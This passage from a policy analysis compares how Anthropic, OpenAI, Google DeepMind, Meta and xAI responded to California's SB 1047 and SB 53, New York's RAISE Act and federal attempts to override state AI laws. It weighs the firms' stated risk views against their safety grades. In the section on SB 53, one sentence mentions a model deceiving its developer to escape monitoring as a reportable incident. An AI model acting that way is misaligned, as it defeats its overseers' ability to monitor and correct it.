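xAI sits in between. It raised money from outside investors until the merger, and since then it has drawn on SpaceX, which listed its own shares in June 2026 and raised $85.7 billion, including the extra shares sold by the underwriters. This happened so late that for most of the laws at issue xAI counts as a firm that needed investors.

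The firms also have financial ties to one another. Google owned 13.4% of Anthropic's stock after the listing and Amazon owned 14.6%. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Google's stake was already worth about $135 billion and that Google had promised to invest up to $40 billion more. A law that badly hurt Anthropic would cost Google money, even if it helped Google's own models catch up. Microsoft has invested in both Anthropic and OpenAI. When these firms agree about a bill, shared ownership is one more reason to doubt that they reached their opinions independently.

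### Who is ahead

By late 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had the strongest public models, with Meta and xAI behind. The leader has changed over time. OpenAI led in 2023 with GPT-4. Karpf ranked Anthropic first in September 2026, but Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's third quarter as a rough patch in which customers were less happy with its models and impressed by OpenAI's. By November the two companies were about level.

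This makes the market position explanation difficult to apply to these two firms. It predicts that a firm will change its policy each time its rank changes, but ranks change faster than legislatures act, and a bill can easily take a year. The explanation is more useful for Meta and xAI, which were behind the leaders for most of the period.

Zuckerberg writes that companies copy innovations within months and that even a two-month lead is "incredibly valuable." He concludes that America should not slow its labs, though a firm that is behind could equally want the leaders to be slowed.

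### What the firms do

To separate what a firm says from how careful it is, one needs a measure of conduct. The most convenient one is the Future of Life Institute's index, which grades nine companies twice a year. For the July 2026 edition seven outside experts assessed 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence up to June 3. The Future of Life Institute gives these grades for the five firms, where F is a fail and 4.3 is the highest possible score:

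| Firm | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Score | Safety frameworks | Governance and accountability | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | B- | B | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | C+ | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | C | C- | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | C- | D+ | F |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | D | F | F |

The index is an imperfect measure. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long pushed for aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several of its reviewers share its worries. Strict grading affects comparisons between firms less if it lowers everyone's marks than if it penalizes a particular approach. Mistral, a French developer that came last, complained that the index penalizes companies that publish their models for anyone to download and modify.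 Meta does this too, so its grade may be a little harsh.

The grades also cover more than precautions. The institute collects leaders' public statements as evidence, and its reviewers looked at the firms' stance on legislation. Using the overall grade to explain a firm's policy positions would therefore be partly circular. The grades for safety frameworks and for governance suit that purpose better, and they put the firms in the same order.

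xAI's result is the clearest belief-conduct gap among the five. Its owner has put the chance of AI going bad at 10 to 20%. The reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at his company and no sign that it was engaging with existential safety. xAI has published danger thresholds, but no procedure connects crossing one to a decision about releasing the model. The company also did not answer the institute's survey, which the other four did, so it may do a little more than the reviewers could see. It would have to be hiding a great deal to change the picture.

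Meta scored twice as high as xAI, although until recently Meta's leaders mocked the worries Musk was voicing. Leaders' warnings are evidently a poor guide to how their firms behave, but they have some value, since the three firms whose leaders signed the 2023 statement take the top three places.

According to the index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their systems came close to certain danger thresholds, and some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. The reviewers call this moving the goalposts. We would also expect it if the collective action explanation is right, since the firms had promised to stop alone.

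### Traits that come together

| Firm | Leader's stated view of catastrophe | Who controls the firm | Where the money comes from | Position in late 2026 | Index grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Serious since 2023; hardened in 2026 | Co-founders hold 50.1% of the general vote; a trust elects four of seven directors | Investors; listed in November 2026 | Joint leader | C+ |
| OpenAI | Serious in 2023; softer in 2025; backed a slowdown in 2026 | A nonprofit foundation appoints the board | Investors; still private | Joint leader | C |
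| Google DeepMind | Serious and steady (Hassabis); Google's leaders say little | Alphabet's founders | Parent company's other businesses | Close behind | C |
| Meta | Mostly dismissive until 2026; now ranks it below concentrated power | Zuckerberg | Its own other businesses | Behind | D+ |
| xAI | Serious since 2014 (Musk); the company says little outside its safety framework | Musk | Investors until 2026, then SpaceX | Behind | F |

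Google and Meta are the only two of the five firms that can fund AI themselves, and the only two with large, long-established lobbying operations. If both fight a law that the start-ups accept, comparing the firms can't show whether the cause is their lobbying or their size, which is the factor the regulatory capture explanation depends on.

Meta and xAI are also both behind the other firms in AI development, each has one man in control, and they have the lowest grades for conduct. A law that requires safety plans and incident reports costs more for a firm that doesn't already write them. So if these two resist such a law, the reason may be a wish to catch up, the cost of complying, or their owners' temperaments.

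Anthropic and OpenAI, both leading developers, have leaders who warn about the risk, a need for outside capital, and a body meant to protect the mission. When the two firms act alike, any of these could be the reason. Their disagreements are more useful because they leave fewer possible explanations, mainly Altman's softer tone in 2025, the people in charge, and a moderate difference in conduct.

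Meta is the only one of the five firms that is skeptical about catastrophe. Comparing it with xAI is the best available check on whether belief affects policy positions, because xAI has a similar rank and a similar kind of owner, but its owner, Elon Musk, says he is worried. If the two firms take the same positions, Musk's stated beliefs probably have little effect on xAI's positions. The firms also differed in funding until 2026, when xAI became part of SpaceX, and by then most of the laws in question had already passed or failed.

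## California's SB 1047 in 2024

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, a bill to make developers of the largest AI models take precautions against catastrophe. The bill is unusually useful for comparing the five firms because it targeted the kind of danger described in the 2023 statement, and because every firm, or its owner, took a position on it. OpenAI, Google and Meta objected. Anthropic asked for changes and then wrote that the bill was probably worth having, and Musk endorsed it.

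### What the bill required

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million of computing power at market prices. It also covered any model made by retraining ("fine-tuning") a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could change the operation thresholds but not the dollar thresholds, which would rise only with inflation. The definitions applied regardless of where a developer had its headquarters.

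The bill aimed to prevent "critical harms." These included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They also included the same amount of harm from an AI acting with little human oversight, if its conduct would be a crime when done intentionally or recklessly by a person. A catch-all clause covered other harms of similar severity.

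The bill would have required a developer, before training a covered model, to secure it against theft, build the ability to shut it down completely, and adopt a written safety and security protocol. The protocol had to explain how the developer would test for critical harms and when it would order a shutdown. The developer would also have had to follow the protocol, publish a redacted copy, and show the full version to the state's Attorney General on request. The shutdown requirement covered only copies that the developer controlled, so Meta, which lets anyone download its models, would not have needed a way to shut down copies on other people's computers.

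Before release, the developer had to test the model, keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. It could not release a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, so SB 1047 went further than a disclosure law, which only makes developers publish safety plans and report incidents. Developers also had to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026, report safety incidents within 72 hours, and let employees take their concerns to the state. Companies that rented out large computing clusters had to check who their biggest customers were.

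The Attorney General could ask a court to order compliance or award damages. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the state could also seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, the maximum would be $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one, which would do little to deter a company that can afford to train such a model. Damages after a catastrophe could be far larger, so they provided most of the deterrence.

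### The August amendments and the veto

Wiener had narrowed the bill by the time it passed. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, by Calvin, a lawyer for one of the bill's sponsors, lists the changes. Earlier versions let the state seek civil penalties even when a violation had caused no harm or imminent risk. They also created a new regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and made developers certify their compliance under penalty of perjury. The amendments removed these provisions but moved three of the division's tasks to an existing body, the Government Operations Agency. The amended bill required developers to take "reasonable care," the ordinary standard in negligence law, instead of providing "reasonable assurance" that their models were safe.

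A few changes made the bill stricter. Developers had to publish their protocols and audit reports, and the rules for auditors became binding. On balance, though, the changes weakened the bill. Ari Kagan, a co-sponsor who runs an AI start-up, told CalMatters (2024) that losing the division weakened the bill, although he still supported it.

The Assembly passed the bill on August 28. The Senate passed it a day later by 29 votes to 9, as Senator Scott Wiener's office announced in *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29.

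In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models (Office of the Governor of California, 2024). He thought that smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a "false sense of security." He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system was doing something risky, and he wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems can do. But he agreed with Wiener that the state should not wait for a catastrophe. Although OpenAI wanted the veto, Newsom rejected its main argument, writing that a "California-only approach may well be warranted" if Congress did nothing.

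Many people doubted Newsom's first reason, that the bill covered too few models. Mowshowitz pointed out on his blog, thezvi, that Newsom had warned only weeks earlier about the bill's "chilling effect" on small developers, and argued that a broader bill would have had even less chance. He suspected that the real reason was lobbying or presidential ambition. This is a guess, but if Newsom's real worry was that the bill covered too few models, he could have told Senator Scott Wiener so months before. Wiener's office complained afterwards that the companies "face no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers."

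### Anthropic's fifteen requests

On July 23, Anthropic (2024) told the Assembly's Appropriations Committee that it did not support the bill as written but would if lawmakers made all the changes it listed. It objected mainly to "pre-harm enforcement," the state's power to punish a developer for inadequate precautions before anything has gone wrong. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked. Its leaders had spent months drafting its own safety policy, which was less than a year old, and applying it to a single product launch had still exposed many ambiguities. Anthropic said a regulator that had never built a frontier model might well choose the wrong standards, and the industry could then be stuck with them.

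Anthropic wanted the bill to rely on deterrence instead. A developer would have to publish a safety plan and tell the truth about it, but could decide what the plan contained. If a poor plan materially contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share the liability, even if someone else had misused the model. Anthropic argued that an AI developer, unlike the maker of a laptop that a terrorist uses to plan an attack, can train its product to refuse to help.

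The point about ignorance is a good one, but liability deters a company only up to the amount it can lose. A developer might be able to pay for $500 million of damage but not for a pandemic, and no one will be able to sue if people permanently lose control of AI. Deterrence is therefore weakest against the worst outcomes. Anthropic's proposal did leave the state some power to act against "imminent, catastrophic risks," but the state would have to detect them first, and several of its other requests would have made that harder.

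| Anthropic's request | Would it weaken enforcement before harm? | Did Anthropic get it? |
|---|---|---|
| Limit pre-harm enforcement to missing or ignored plans, false statements and imminent catastrophe | Yes | Mostly; the state could still seek court orders |
| After a catastrophe, judge the developer's care partly by the quality of its plan | No; it sharpens liability | Yes |
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Yes | Yes, but another agency took over some tasks |
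| Drop uniform pricing for computing power and AI models | No | Yes |
| Drop identity checks on large cloud customers, as duplicating federal rules | Yes; the state would know less about who trains large models | No |
| Protect whistleblowers only on false statements and breaches of the plan | Yes; fewer warnings would reach the state | No |
| Expect less precise and repeatable testing procedures | Slightly | Partly; developers could specify tests later |
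| Make clear that outsiders may test a model early | No | Yes; the final text allows "reasonable evaluation" |
| Remove criminal penalties and "perjury" | Slightly | Yes |
| Exclude US military and intelligence operations, and drop the catch-all harm | Slightly; fewer harms would count | No; the catch-all stayed |
| Publish a redacted plan instead of filing documents with the division | No; the public would see more | Yes |
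| Drop whistleblower duties involving contractors | Yes | Partly; contractors could use the developer's process |
| Raise the threshold at which retraining creates a new covered model | Slightly; fewer models would count | Partly; $10 million |
| Lock away a dangerous model's weights (its learned parameters) instead of deleting them | Slightly | In effect; the bill stopped naming deletion as a remedy |
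| Allow 15 days to report incidents, not 72 hours | Yes; warnings would come later | No |

Eleven of Anthropic's fifteen requests would have weakened enforcement before harm occurred, six of them clearly. Anthropic got most of what it wanted on the two most important requests, narrower penalties and no new regulator. The final bill was even more lenient on penalties than Anthropic had proposed. Anthropic's proposal would have let the state punish a developer simply for failing to publish a plan, but under the final text that developer faced a court order and not the penalty tied to computing costs. Wiener mostly refused the requests that would have kept information from the state.

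On August 21 Anthropic (2024) wrote to Governor Newsom that the bill was now about halfway between the original and the version Anthropic wanted. Amodei, who signed the letter, judged that "its benefits likely outweigh its costs" but added that the company was "not certain of this." He called the burden on firms like his feasible, but still worried about the Attorney General's power to seek court orders before any harm occurred and about how the audits would work. The letter was useful to the bill's supporters because most of the industry was predicting serious damage, but it was not an endorsement and included about a page of doubts.

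Anthropic sounded harsher in 2025, when it endorsed another California bill and wrote of the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts." In its August 2024 letter, it had called the required protocols "flexible" and noted that their details were up to the companies. The later remark may refer to the early drafts, but it would lead readers to think that Anthropic had opposed the bill.

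### OpenAI, Google and Meta

OpenAI (2024) also sent its letter on August 21, after the amendments, and opposed the bill, arguing that the federal government should regulate frontier models. It said that biological and nuclear risks are matters of national security, that federal agencies have the expertise to handle them, and that states would compete with those agencies for a small number of experts. It also said that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation, drive engineers out of California and weaken America's position against China.

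Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill," as quoted in Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He was nearly right. OpenAI objected to giving the Attorney General and a new state board a role in preventing weapons risks, but it did not argue that any particular test, audit or deadline was a mistake. Wiener told reporters that he too would have preferred a federal law. According to CalMatters, he considered Congress paralyzed and said it had passed no major technology regulation since the 1990s except the TikTok ban.

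In its letter, OpenAI named three federal bills it supported. One would have given congressional backing to the US AI Safety Institute, a government body that studied and tested AI models. Another would have widened access to computing power and data for research, and the third would have paid for AI education. As OpenAI described them, none of the bills would have required developers to do anything. The letter did not mention the licensing agency that Altman had requested in 2023, which would have been at least as strong a measure as SB 1047.

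Google registered as "Oppose Unless Amended." It warned lawmakers that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). The Future of Life Institute attributes the opposition to Google DeepMind and reports that the company objected to pre-release testing and state oversight and asked California to align with federal efforts.

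Meta registered its position as "Concerns," but its letter was harsher than that label suggests. In June, Rob Sherman, a privacy executive at Meta, accused Wiener of "creating a mandate to meet standards that don’t exist," as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. He also argued that companies would stop publishing their models openly if they were held responsible for what strangers did with them. Meta had a point, because a developer's duty of care extended to modified copies and nobody can recall a model that the public has downloaded. The August amendments partly addressed this objection. A developer would be responsible for a harm only if its own model had materially contributed to it, and anyone who spent more than $10 million retraining a model would become the responsible developer of the new one.

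The trade groups were blunter. In late August, the California Chamber of Commerce and other business groups told legislators in *FLOOR ALERT* (2024) that "no amount of fine-tuning or clarification" could fix the bill, so they were objecting to the bill itself rather than its drafting.

Some of the bill's opponents had no AI company to protect. In a letter published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024), Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, opposed the bill and wrote that she rarely contacted California's legislature about state bills but felt obliged to in this case. OpenAI quoted her in its own letter. Supporters included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024), around 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

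### Musk's endorsement

Two days before the Assembly voted, Musk posted that "California should probably pass the SB 1047 AI safety bill." He described the decision as a "tough call," cited the "risk to the public" from AI and said he had advocated AI regulation for over 20 years, as Fortune (2024) reported.

If investor pressure explained developers' positions on the bill, Musk would probably have opposed it. xAI depended on outside money, having raised $6 billion that May from a group that included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. On August 2 Andreessen Horowitz (2024) wrote to Wiener that the bill would "hinder innovation and investment." Musk backed it anyway. He may be a special case, because investors compete to put money into his companies and he can risk annoying a few of them. OpenAI may have felt a pressure that he did not.

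Market position does not explain the developers' responses to the bill any better. If it did, companies behind their rivals would have objected, as Meta did. But xAI was also behind and did not object, while OpenAI objected despite being at or near the front.

Cynics argue that Musk supported the bill to hinder OpenAI. He had co-founded the company and fallen out with its leaders, and he was suing it that August. His post came five days after OpenAI's letter, and he gave up nothing by writing it. xAI had far fewer users than OpenAI, so a liability law probably threatened it less.

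SB 1047 would have covered xAI even if Musk carried out his threat to leave California, according to *Elon Musk unexpectedly offers support for California's AI bill* (2024). xAI would have had more work to do than OpenAI, which had already published a safety framework like the one the bill required, while xAI had not. Musk had also been warning about AI since 2014, long before he had a rival company to promote. His endorsement of the bill is weak evidence about what he believes, because he might have been motivated by worry or revenge, and could easily have been motivated by both. It is stronger evidence about the influence of money, because xAI's need for capital did not stop him from endorsing the bill, whatever his motive.

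### Which firms showed a gap

| Firm | Position on SB 1047 | Code |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed it after the amendments | Gap |
| Google DeepMind | Google registered "Oppose Unless Amended" | Gap |
| Anthropic | "Support If Amended" in July; cautiously favorable in August, without an endorsement | Gap in July, then unclear |
| Meta | Registered "Concerns" and argued against it | No gap, because its leaders did not accept the risk |
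| xAI | Musk endorsed it | No gap |

The code for Anthropic is the most debatable. The definition of a gap includes seeking changes that weaken a rule, and most of Anthropic's requests would have weakened the bill. A firm that sincerely thinks a lighter law would prevent more catastrophes does not contradict itself by asking for one, but excusing every firm that regards its own amendments as improvements would excuse nearly all of them. After August 21 Anthropic leaned toward the bill but still withheld formal support, so "unclear" seems fairer than "no gap."

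The gap between Google's warnings and its position on SB 1047 may exist because different parts of the company were responsible for each. Google sent the letters on the bill, while the best-known warnings came from Hassabis and his colleagues at DeepMind. That explanation does not fit OpenAI, which had no parent company and whose chief strategy officer signed its letter.

SB 1047 should have appealed to any firm that wanted to be careful but feared that careless rivals would undercut it. All five developers did business in California, so the law would have bound them all. Anthropic made roughly this argument to Newsom, noting that some developers had no safety plan and that nothing stopped the others from misdescribing theirs. OpenAI and Google already had plans and stood to gain if Meta and xAI had to write them too, yet both resisted the bill. They could reply that it might not reach Chinese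 developers, but the federal law that OpenAI preferred would have had the same gap and would have covered few, if any, additional American rivals. The collective action problem can explain Anthropic's letter and perhaps Musk's post, but not the opposition to the bill. That explanation might have had more force if the bill had limited how fast developers could advance, since a firm loses most when it alone stops advancing.

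Google and Meta are large firms that opposed a rule sparing small ones, which appears consistent with regulatory capture. But Meta objected mainly to the bill's effects on open models and start-ups, although the bill exempted most start-ups. Anthropic's requests are evidence against the theory, because it wanted a higher threshold for retrained models so that the burden fell on larger companies. It also wanted the state to be able to raise the main threshold but not lower it.

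Anthropic also partly wanted to wait for evidence. It wanted disclosure immediately and thought that prescriptive rules might make sense in "as little as 2-3 years," so it should have become more open to them by 2026 or 2027.

If Anthropic objected to SB 1047's methods rather than to regulation itself, one would expect its opposition to soften as lawmakers met its objections, and one would expect it to propose an alternative of similar strength. Its opposition did soften. Lawmakers made roughly half the changes it asked for, and it moved roughly halfway to support. Its record on the alternative is mixed, because its version was binding but would have done much less before a catastrophe occurred.

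OpenAI does worse on both counts. It came out against the bill after Wiener had softened it, and the federal measures it offered put no duties on developers. It may have sincerely believed that the federal government should set these rules, but then one would expect it to name a federal rule it wanted to follow.

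## State disclosure laws and the attempt to override them in 2025

After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom asked a group of academics how California should regulate frontier models. Senator Wiener used advice from their June 2025 report in SB 53, a much less demanding bill that Newsom signed on September 29. New York enacted a similar law, the RAISE Act, that December. Both laws require disclosure but don't let the state block a model. While the states were working on them, some members of Congress, and later the White House, tried to stop states from regulating AI at all. Any firm that had resisted SB 1047 as too burdensome or badly designed now had a less demanding law it could support.

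### What SB 53 and the RAISE Act require

SB 53 puts most of its duties on companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and addresses catastrophic risk, protects its models from theft, and manages models it uses only internally. It must follow this framework and publicly justify any material change within 30 days. With each new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and say to what extent outside evaluators took part. The law also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk and protects safety staff who report dangers.

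SB 53 sets no standard that a framework has to meet. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis of the nearly final bill, says the bill "simply requires developers to explain whether and how" they manage risks. A company could therefore comply by publishing a weak framework and following it.

Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to tell the authorities if lives are in imminent danger. The definition of an incident is narrow. The theft of a model, for example, counts only if it results in death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring counts even without an injury, if this happens outside a test and materially raises the risk of catastrophe.

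The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $1 million every eight minutes. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million and required independent audits from 2030, but legislators lowered the penalty and dropped the audits to satisfy opponents.

New York started with a bill closer to SB 1047. The RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 required yearly audits and prohibited large developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. After lobbying by the tech industry, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed to scale it back (Ha, 2025, *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety*). She signed the original in December on the understanding that legislators would amend it, and signed the amended version in March 2026. The amendments removed the audits, the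 deployment ban and the whistleblower protections, and cut the maximum fines by 90 percent, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

| | SB 1047 (final text) | SB 53 | RAISE Act as first signed | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ban on releasing a model with unreasonable risk | Yes | No | Yes | No |
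| Independent audits | Yearly | No | Yearly | No |
| Usual deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Fate | Vetoed, September 2024 | In force since January 2026 | Replaced, March 2026 | Takes effect January 2027 |

The new laws' lack of a ban on reckless releases matters more than their fines. SB 1047 would have let California sue over a reckless release even if the developer had written an excellent plan. Under either of the new laws, a state can punish a developer for breaking the rules it wrote for itself or for hiding something, but not for having bad rules.

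The amended RAISE Act creates an office in New York's Department of Financial Services, paid for by the large developers, that can consider additional reporting requirements without a new legislative vote. This makes the act slightly stronger than SB 53 in one respect, since California's officials can only recommend changes to the legislature.

### What the firms said about the two laws

On September 8, 2025, Anthropic became the first large AI company to endorse SB 53, KQED reported. It preferred a federal law but did not want to wait for one. Its main reason was competition. Without a legal duty, it said, laboratories "could face growing incentives to dial back their own safety and disclosure programs," which is the collective action explanation. Anthropic also wanted the law to eventually require more detail about safety tests and let regulators update the rules.

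Endorsing SB 53 required little of Anthropic. The company noted that the bill would formalize what it already did. The bill was also weaker than the one Anthropic had proposed in 2024, which would have made a developer with a poor plan share liability for a catastrophe. Anthropic also pointed out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had similar practices, so the law would have required little of them too, but neither endorsed it.

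OpenAI never publicly opposed SB 53 by name. On August 11, while the bill was pending, its chief global affairs officer wrote to Newsom asking California to treat a developer as compliant with state requirements once it had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI or a safety agreement with a federal agency (Lehane, 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*). OpenAI had already committed to work with one such agency, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates models for dangers to national security. It had also announced that it would sign the European code. Under its own proposal, OpenAI could therefore have satisfied California's rules without doing anything new. The letter did not specify what should happen if a company broke an agreement it had signed.

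Lehane argued that states cannot run tests that need secret information and national security expertise. This is true, but SB 53 did not require California to test anything. He also wrote that the European code contained requirements similar to many that California was considering. If so, complying with both should take little more work than complying with one.

His complaint about duplication was more reasonable, and the final bill partly addressed it. California can accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of its own if the federal rule is at least as strict. OpenAI's version did not include that condition.

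OpenAI requested an exemption that would have left SB 53 with no practical effect on the company. That was an attempt to weaken the bill, so there is a gap between OpenAI's risk warnings and its policy position. The Future of Life Institute lists OpenAI as having no public stance on SB 53, which is technically correct but leaves out this request.

The other three firms said very little in their own names. The Assembly committee's register of supporters and opponents lists Anthropic but none of its four rivals. Meta called SB 53 a step in the right direction, with room for improvement, but only after the legislature had passed it. xAI said nothing about SB 53 or RAISE, although Musk had endorsed the much stricter SB 1047 a year before. He may have thought such a mild law wasn't worth a post, or lost interest once there was no public fight with OpenAI to join.

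Trade groups said more. The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, which represents Google among others, jointly opposed SB 53 unless it was amended. They called a $1 million fine excessive for "a possible paperwork error." OpenAI had asked California a month earlier to spare small developers, but the trade groups objected that the bill did so, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek as a small developer with a powerful model.

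A trade group's letter is a compromise among many members and may not match any one company's view, so it would be wrong to infer Google's position from TechNet's letter. But a company can also let its trade group make an argument that it would rather not sign itself. Opposition to the RAISE Act is ambiguous in the same way, because it included several groups with ties to Google and Meta. The Future of Life Institute treats those groups' opposition as Meta's own, which goes a little too far.

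Anthropic's record on RAISE is less flattering than its record on SB 53. Jack Clark, the co-founder who leads its policy work, criticized the bill in 2025, when it still contained the audits, the deployment ban and the large fines. Anthropic later claimed to have helped pass the law. That claim is compatible with Clark's criticism if Anthropic meant the amended version, which nearly copies SB 53. But New York's legislature passed the strict version without Anthropic's endorsement. Between 2024 and 2025, Anthropic fully endorsed the bill that only required disclosure, but did not endorse either bill that would have let a state forbid a release.

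### The moratorium and the executive order

In the spring of 2025 the House of Representatives put a ten-year ban on state AI regulation into President Trump's tax and spending bill. Senator Ted Cruz rewrote the ban to fit the Senate's rules, and Republicans on his committee tied it to federal money for internet infrastructure. The ban reached well beyond catastrophic risk and would have stopped states from enforcing laws on sexually explicit and political deepfakes, according to Duffy in *US Senate votes to strike controversial AI regulation moratorium*.

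Senator Marsha Blackburn negotiated a milder version of the moratorium with Cruz, then abandoned it within a day. She told the Senate, "This body has proven it cannot legislate on emerging technology," in a speech quoted by IAPP, a privacy professionals' association. She said the states had passed the laws that Congress had not. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. The vote understates support for the moratorium, because Cruz himself voted to remove it once the deal had collapsed.

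The measure was the top priority for Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025). *US Senate removes controversial 'AI moratorium' from budget bill* (Bellan, 2025) lists Altman among the executives who favored it. Amodei opposed it in the New York Times as "far too blunt an instrument," though he found its motives understandable (The Hill, *Anthropic CEO*). He asked for a federal transparency standard instead.

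*American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation* (Meyer, 2025) compares the proposals companies sent the White House for a national AI plan, which were due by mid-March 2025. Google took a middle position. It wanted a single national framework to replace state laws, and it accepted federal rules if they dealt with particular uses of AI and did not hold developers responsible for misuse. OpenAI also wanted to override state laws, but with a voluntary arrangement in which companies would let the government test their models in return for contracts and warnings about security threats. Meyer points out that OpenAI had already agreed to such testing under President Biden.

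When Congress would not override state AI laws, Trump tried to act without it. His order of December 11, 2025, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), told the Attorney General to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. It also told the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws and to withhold some broadband money from states that had them. Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination was the only one criticized by name. But the list had to include laws that might force developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment, and a hostile official could try to put SB 53 or RAISE in that category.

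The order has had less effect than its language suggests. The Attorney General created the task force in January 2026. The Commerce Department's list was due by March 11 but was still unpublished when the Justice Department joined a lawsuit against Colorado's law in late April, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. Colorado replaced the law in May, before any court had ruled. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that two House members released a draft in June that would have overridden certain state laws for three years. By November, however, one of the two wanted to let stricter state laws stand. No federal statute had overridden state laws by the end of that month, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).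 Alan Butler, who runs EPIC, argues that the president has no power to override them alone.

xAI kept quiet about three attempts to regulate or deregulate frontier AI, but it brought the Colorado suit, so it was evidently quite willing to fight a state when it cared. The suit does not show a gap between xAI's risk warnings and its policy positions, because Colorado's law was about discrimination, not catastrophe.

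### Are fifty state regimes unworkable?

The companies' case against state laws is that each state will define its terms differently, and that a company will spend more on reconciling the definitions than on safety. OpenAI (2025) counted 1,000 AI bills in state legislatures that year and warned of a patchwork drawn from them. It compared this to entangling California's aerospace industry in state-by-state rules during the Space Race. Small companies would suffer most, it argued, because they cannot spread the cost. (After OpenAI changed its approach to state law in 2026, a critic quoted by Fortune (2026) used much the same argument against OpenAI.)

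The worry about differing state laws has some basis. California's SB 53 and New York's original RAISE Act covered much the same companies and dangers but defined both differently. SB 53 identified large developers by their revenue, while the RAISE Act used their spending on computation. The threshold for a catastrophe was more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt in SB 53 and 100 in the RAISE Act. It would have been a nuisance for developers if many more states had passed their own variations. California apparently accepts this concern, since SB 53 prevents cities and counties in the state from regulating frontier models.

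However, New York then copied most of California's definitions. The most obvious remaining difference is the reporting deadline, and a company can satisfy both states by reporting within 72 hours. The two laws do not seriously conflict, because obeying one does not mean breaking the other. The argument is stronger for the hundreds of bills on other subjects, but a firm mainly worried about those could have asked Congress to leave catastrophic risk to the states in the meantime.

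The usual reply to the patchwork argument is that the moratorium would have removed state rules before any federal rule existed to replace them. *Anthropic’s CEO wrote an op-ed against the proposed 10-year moratorium* quotes Amodei's complaint that this would be "the worst of both worlds," with neither state action nor a national policy. Trump justifies his order as a measure to use "until such a national standard exists," which concedes that none exists yet. A supporter could answer that Congress will act only once state laws are blocked, but that seems unlikely, since companies that no longer faced state laws would have less reason to want a federal one.

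### OpenAI and Anthropic compared

| Firm | SB 53 | RAISE Act | Overriding state laws | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Endorsed it | Criticized the strict version; later claimed credit | Opposed the moratorium | No gap on SB 53; a mild one on the strict RAISE Act |
| OpenAI | Asked for an exemption without naming the bill | No stance recorded in 2025 | Supported it | Gap |
| Google DeepMind | Nothing in its own name | Nothing in its own name | Google supported it, with a light federal framework | Mild gap |
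| Meta | Mild praise after passage | Opposition through trade groups | Supported it | No gap, because its leaders did not accept the risk |
| xAI | Silent | Silent | Silent | Mild gap at most |

OpenAI and Anthropic both warned of catastrophe in 2025, and both needed enormous amounts of outside capital, but they took different sides on a law that required little more than what both were already doing. So needing outside capital does not by itself make a firm resist rules.

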